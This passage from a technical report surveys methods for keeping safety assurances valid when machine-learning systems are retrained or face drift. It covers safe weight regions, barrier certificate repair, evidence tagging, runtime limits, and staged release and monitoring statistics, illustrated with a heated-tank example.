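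Suppose the tank's owner had used this method and required the model to keep two answers right. One is the false warning from the earlier example, with a rate of rise of 0.9 and no steam. The other is a real warning with a rate of 1.2 and no steam. Both answers stay right if the first weight is between 0.84 and 1.11. Retraining would like to raise that weight to 1.2, but the method stops it at 1.11. The warning that the owner wanted to fix, with a rate of 1.4 and steam, now scores:

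1.11 × 1.4 − 0.5 = 1.054

The model now correctly accepts this warning and still rejects the false one, which scores 0.999. But a false warning with a rate of 0.95, which the old version rejected, would now score 1.05. The new version accepts it because nobody had included it in the specification.

In larger problems, the specification is usually an average. The maker can guarantee that accuracy stays above 90 percent, for example, but an update inside the box may still break some cases while it repairs others. The guarantee also needs a margin because the sample is finite. For N examples and a permitted chance β of being wrong, one valid margin is:

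√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples and a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. The worst weights in the box must therefore score at least 94.8 percent on the sample to support a claim of 90 percent.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. A network trained in the ordinary way tends to forget earlier digits as it learns new ones. In the hardest test, where the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, their method was competitive with other ways of reducing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

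The guarantee can leave the model little room to learn. In a separate test with two tasks, accuracy on the second was 20 percent when the method looked for the largest box. It rose to about 39 percent when the method held fixed the weights that mattered most to the first task, and to 73 percent when it had a sample of data from the second task in advance. The results varied a lot between runs. The method therefore works much better when the maker knows roughly what the next update will be for, so it suits a predetermined change control plan. The researchers mention the FDA's rules as a possible use.

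The extra computing was modest, at about 43 seconds for two digit tasks compared with 16 for ordinary training. Network size is a bigger obstacle, because the bounds get looser in deeper networks and can leave the early layers almost frozen. For photographs, the researchers kept most of a larger network fixed and applied the method only to the part that chose the answer. To detect hate speech and classify the sentiment of text in several languages, they trained a single layer on top of commercial language models. Their guarantee covers only that layer, so it would no longer hold if a supplier replaced the underlying model.

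*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the idea to systems that learn by trial and error which action to take. An engineer labels every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as switching on the heater in an empty tank. The method then looks for a region of weights in which the system never chooses a labelled action, and confines later training to that region. The researchers have tested it only on small grid worlds, where an engineer can list every state. It guards only against dangers covered by the labels, so it would not have protected the tank from a fire that nobody had thought of.

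*In-Cell Learning* also confines updates to a permitted set, in this case for language models stored in a compressed 4-bit form, and proves that training cannot leave the set. The proof covers only one of the eight steps in the paper's argument that a released model can safely keep learning. Six others rest on measurements, and the remaining one is still open.

### Repairing a proof when the surroundings change

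A proof can also stop applying while the software stays the same. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a machine that encounters a new obstacle after its makers have proved it safe.

Their proofs use a barrier certificate, a function B that gives each state a number. It must satisfy three conditions:

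- B is zero or less in every state where the system can start.
- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the next value of B is at most λ times the present one, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1.

A system that starts at or below zero therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a controller moves the tank's level halfway towards 80 litres every minute. The tank starts with at most 40 litres and overflows at 100. The function B = level − 90, with λ = ½, meets all three conditions. The owner then fits an electrical part, which must stay dry, at the 85-litre mark. At 85 litres B is −5, so the certificate no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. But the controller never takes the level above 80, and B = level − 82 proves that the part will stay dry. If the part were at the 75-litre mark, no function could prove this, and the controller would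 need a lower target.

The method first adjusts only the last layer of the certificate, which is itself a neural network. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both. These changes apply only in a region around the obstacle. The method then checks that the system stays safe as it enters and leaves that region.

Lv and colleagues tried this on four simulated control problems, adding five obstacles to each in turn, and it succeeded every time. Most of the repairs they list took between 10 seconds and about a minute, although one took more than 15 minutes. Retraining from scratch with a two-hour limit succeeded in only three cases. In those three, local repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, a reported average of 17.3. The repaired controllers scored an average of 16.2 percent lower on their original tasks.

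This method could handle problems such as a new shelf in a cleaning robot's path. It requires an accurate model of how the machine moves and a sensing system that first detects the obstacle. It would not help with most drift in hospitals, because a gradual change in patients or records has no location that a sensor could report.

### Reusing part of the safety case

When a maker retrains a model, current practice is to repeat the whole safety assessment. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose repeating only the parts that the change has affected. The researchers, at the University of York, had earlier developed a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. Their proposal adds steps for use after deployment:

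1. While writing the safety case, engineers look for assumptions that would undermine the argument if they became false, and build a monitor for each. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, one monitor would detect children's voices.
2. If a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model, people who understand the safety case assess which parts of it no longer hold.
3. They decide whether to restrict how the system is used or to retrain the model. If they retrain it, they try to keep part of the model fixed, so that they have less to reassess.
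4. They update the affected parts of the safety case, along with the monitors.

The monitors are the most useful part of this proposal for software that drifts. A monitor can trigger a review when nobody has proposed a change, and it gives the reviewers a specific assumption to examine.

The plan to reuse evidence is less developed. Checks on the labels of old training data can remain valid after retraining, as can the system's requirements. Test results for the finished model are harder to reuse, since retraining even one layer can change any answer. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing a model retrained in steps. There is also no guidance on when to gather new data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use.

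### Tags that show which evidence has lapsed

A large safety case can contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, and it is easy to miss one that depends on a changed part. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling each item with the things it depends on, so that software can point out suspect evidence. It compares this method with "make", a tool that programmers use to find which files are out of date.

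For the tank, the results might look like this:

| Evidence | Tags | After new weights | After new sensor firmware | After a new liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test of the cut-out | Cut-out, liquid | Valid | Valid | Lapsed |
| Accuracy test of the warning model | Weights, sensor, liquid | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| Trace of the code that shows warnings | Code, compiler | Valid | Valid | Valid |
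| Trial with operators | Weights, display | Lapsed | Valid | Valid |

The bottom row contains a mistake. The trial tested whether operators could spot the model's errors, and new sensor firmware or a new liquid could change those errors. Nobody tagged the trial with either, so the software wrongly reports it as still valid. Tags work well for tracking dependencies that engineers know about, but an incomplete set can make old evidence look more reliable than it is.

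Engineers can make some tags more precise by adding a number, such as a minimum accuracy, and rechecking it whenever new data arrive. Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, describe a partly automated method for safety arguments about training data. If the range of possible inputs changes, the method traces the effect on datasets and performance requirements and recommends how engineers should respond. They demonstrated it on a system that detects pedestrians.

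The same links can help engineers monitor a system in use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in a safety case still holds. Lee and colleagues recommend setting alert thresholds for these indicators and dating each piece of evidence so that engineers can trace it to the version it came from. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses data from operation to revise the level of confidence in a safety argument. All these methods require that someone has already written the relevant claim.

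### Limits that no version can cross

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by proving properties of a limit around the software instead of the software itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design called the Simplex architecture. A learned controller runs the machine most of the time while a monitor checks its behaviour. If the monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a simpler, already verified controller takes over. Another option is a shield, a filter that replaces a dangerous command with a safe one.

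A fixed limit is more practical to prove things about than a large learned model, which is difficult to specify and too big for most methods of proof. The limit can be small and precise, and it can stay the same when the model changes, so the proof does not need repeating after every update.

An argument that relies on a limit has to establish several things:

- The states inside the limit include no danger that the safety analysis has missed.
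- The limit acts soon enough, whatever any version commands.
- No version can switch it off, change its settings or corrupt its readings.
- The machine is safe after the limit has acted.

The second of these is easy to get wrong. Suppose the tank's owner fits a wired switch that stops the pump at a high level. The tank holds 100 litres, the switch can misjudge the level by 2 litres, and the pump takes 3 seconds to stop. The current software runs the pump at 5 litres a minute, so only a quarter of a litre flows in during those 3 seconds, and a setting of 97.7 litres seems safe. But the pump can deliver 20 litres a minute. If a later version used its full speed, another litre would flow in:

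97.7 + 2 + 1 = 100.7 litres

The tank would overflow. For the limit to hold for every version, the engineer has to assume the pump runs at full speed and set the switch at 97 litres or lower.

The last claim is easy to support for the tank, which is safe with the pump and heater off. Many machines cannot be made safe by switching them off. An aircraft in flight, for example, needs a backup controller that can keep flying it, and the engineers must verify that controller too.

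The monitor should also share as little as possible with the software it checks. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, warns that systems with shared data and internal representations can fail together. A second neural network trained on the same examples may therefore miss the same dangers as the first. A float switch is much less sophisticated, but there is no reason for it to fail at the same moment as the model.

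In work for the UK's defence research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for arguments about such monitors. They divide the monitor into environmental, health and behaviour guards. For the tank, these could check the room temperature, the condition of the sensors and the commands to the pump. They also ask engineers to list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be wrong, such as limescale jamming the tank's float.

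### What a limit cannot see

A limit protects only against what it measures. The tank's cut-out did not prevent the dry-heater fire because its probe was in cool air. Zheng and colleagues say that in systems that rely on cameras and other sensors, better perception alone cannot remove all the uncertainty about what is in an unfamiliar place. A limit that keeps a car away from pedestrians works only when something has detected them.

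Some harms happen without anything exceeding a physical limit. If a hospital model fails to flag a patient with sepsis, for example, no command or value is out of range. A device that could recognise the missing alert would have to detect sepsis itself.

Anisimov and colleagues point out that a limit such as a shield may also hide that a retrained system has forgotten how to behave safely. Engineers can reduce this problem by recording each time the limit acts. In one test by Lv and colleagues, with three new obstacles, a shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs, and 3 percent of the runs still failed. If interventions became that frequent after an update, an operator would have good reason to investigate before the limit itself failed.

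### Counting harm after a release

Some faults will get past every earlier check, and staged release and monitoring are meant to catch them. The maker gives the new version to a few users first, watches for trouble and returns to the old version if necessary. Whether this works depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem.

Suppose a system harms someone in 1 of every 100,000 uses, and an update raises this to 1 in 10,000. All users get the update at once, and they use the system 10,000 times a day. Over three days, the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.3 to 3. The maker sets an alarm to go off if there are at least three events in three days. If events occur independently and m is the expected number, the chance of an alarm is:

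1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

This gives about 58 percent after the update and 0.4 percent without it. The alarm would therefore miss a tenfold increase in harm 42 percent of the time during the first three days. Changing the rule improves one figure at the expense of something else:

| Alarm rule | Chance of an alarm if harm has risen | Chance if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 events in 3 days | 80 percent | 3.7 percent |
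| 3 events in 3 days | 58 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 4 events in 3 days | 35 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 4 events in 7 days | 92 percent | 0.6 percent |

Waiting a week makes the alarm much more reliable, but by then the new version will have harmed seven people on average. Repeated checks also raise the chance of at least one false alarm. If the maker applies the original rule to every three-day period for a year, that chance is about 36 percent, even if nothing changes.

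These figures assume that the maker hears about each event immediately. In a hospital, confirming a harmful mistake can take weeks, and the system may handle thousands of patients in that time.

### Why a small first stage may find nothing

If the maker starts with 5 percent of the uses, or 500 a day, the expected harm over three days falls from three events to 0.15. But the alarm then has only a 0.05 percent chance of going off in that time, and it would take 60 days to expect three events. A quiet first stage is therefore good evidence against frequent harm, but very little evidence against harm as rare as this.

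One solution is to count a more common event that tends to precede accidents. Picardi and colleagues suggest emergency stops, or the times a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. Suppose such near misses are 100 times as common as harm, and the update makes both ten times as frequent. The 500 daily uses would then produce five near misses a day instead of one every two days. An alarm set to go off at four near misses in a day would have a 73 percent chance of going off on the first day, compared with 0.2 percent if nothing had changed. The expected number of harmful events by the end of that day would be only 0.05.

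Monitoring near misses works only if they rise with the harm. An update that causes accidents in a new way may not change the number of near misses. For instance, counting high-level alarms in the tank would not reveal that the new software was running the heater dry.

The first users also need to resemble the rest. If the maker starts with its most experienced customers, they may avoid or correct mistakes that would hurt others.

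### When going back is possible

Rollback can be faster than finding the cause of a problem, as when Airbus told airlines to return to the A320's earlier software. But the old version must still run in the current system. If the update changed how the tank's controller stores its records, the old version might misread them. A supplier may also have withdrawn the old version of a hosted model. A maker who plans to use rollback therefore needs to test it before releasing the update.

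Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for arguing that a change is safe to deploy. It requires evidence that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers have made and installed them correctly, and that the system for distributing them can be trusted. The same requirements apply to a rollback, which is also a software change.

Rolling back an update does not help with drift, because the old version receives the same inputs. It also brings back the old version's mistakes, which users who have adapted to the new version may no longer expect.

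### Detecting drift without the right answers

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a model's answers with the right ones, but these may arrive late or never. Picardi and colleagues suggest several other signs:

- Two sensors that used to agree start to disagree.
- A measurement such as moisture in the air shows that conditions have become harder for a camera.
- The model's answers break the laws of physics, as when a pedestrian disappears between two frames of video.
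- An answer is implausible in context, such as a 30 mph sign on a British motorway.

Comparing two sensors can be a very sensitive way to detect a change. Suppose they normally disagree on about 20 of every 1,000 readings. If the readings are independent, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 11 and 29. A count of 50 would be strong evidence of a change, even if nobody knows which sensor is right.

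None of these signs shows that the system has become dangerous. A hospital might admit many more young patients without its model making more mistakes. A concept shift can also leave the inputs unchanged. Someone still has to obtain correct answers for a sample of cases from time to time, and the people using the system need a simple way to report problems.

### Matching the support to the problem

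These methods are not interchangeable, so an engineer has to choose them according to the change that is likely to occur.

| Support | Retraining | Drift | An accident type nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the difference | Limits how much outputs can change | Still holds for inputs in the set, but does not show whether answers are right | Cannot reveal it |
| Safe region of weights | Preserves the stated performance | Lapses if the data change | Cannot reveal it |
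| Certificate repair | Can adjust the controller near an obstacle | Covers only new dangers that someone has located | Cannot reveal it |
| Transfer assurance and tags | Show which evidence to renew | Can detect broken assumptions if monitors exist | Cannot reveal it |
| Fixed limit | Holds for any version | Holds while its own assumptions do | May prevent it, but may not identify it |
| Staged release and rollback | Reduce the harm from a bad version | Rollback does not help | Can reveal it if it occurs during a stage |
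| Monitoring in use | Detects harm after a delay | Can detect it and prompt a review | Can reveal it if people report any kind of harm |

For retraining, a fixed physical limit gives the strongest protection where one exists. Where none exists, a maker can combine a safe region of weights with a staged release. The proof ensures that the properties the maker specified still hold, and the staged release may expose problems outside that specification. For drift, monitoring is essential, because conditions can change without any change to the proof or safety case.

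Only real use can reveal an accident type that is missing from the analysis, the specification and the tests. If the tank's new software started a fire once in every 100,000 fills, a fleet making 10,000 fills a day would have a fire about every ten days. But if the incident form offered only "overflow" and "overheated liquid", operators might record the fires as overheating, and the engineers reading the totals would see a familiar accident becoming slightly more common.
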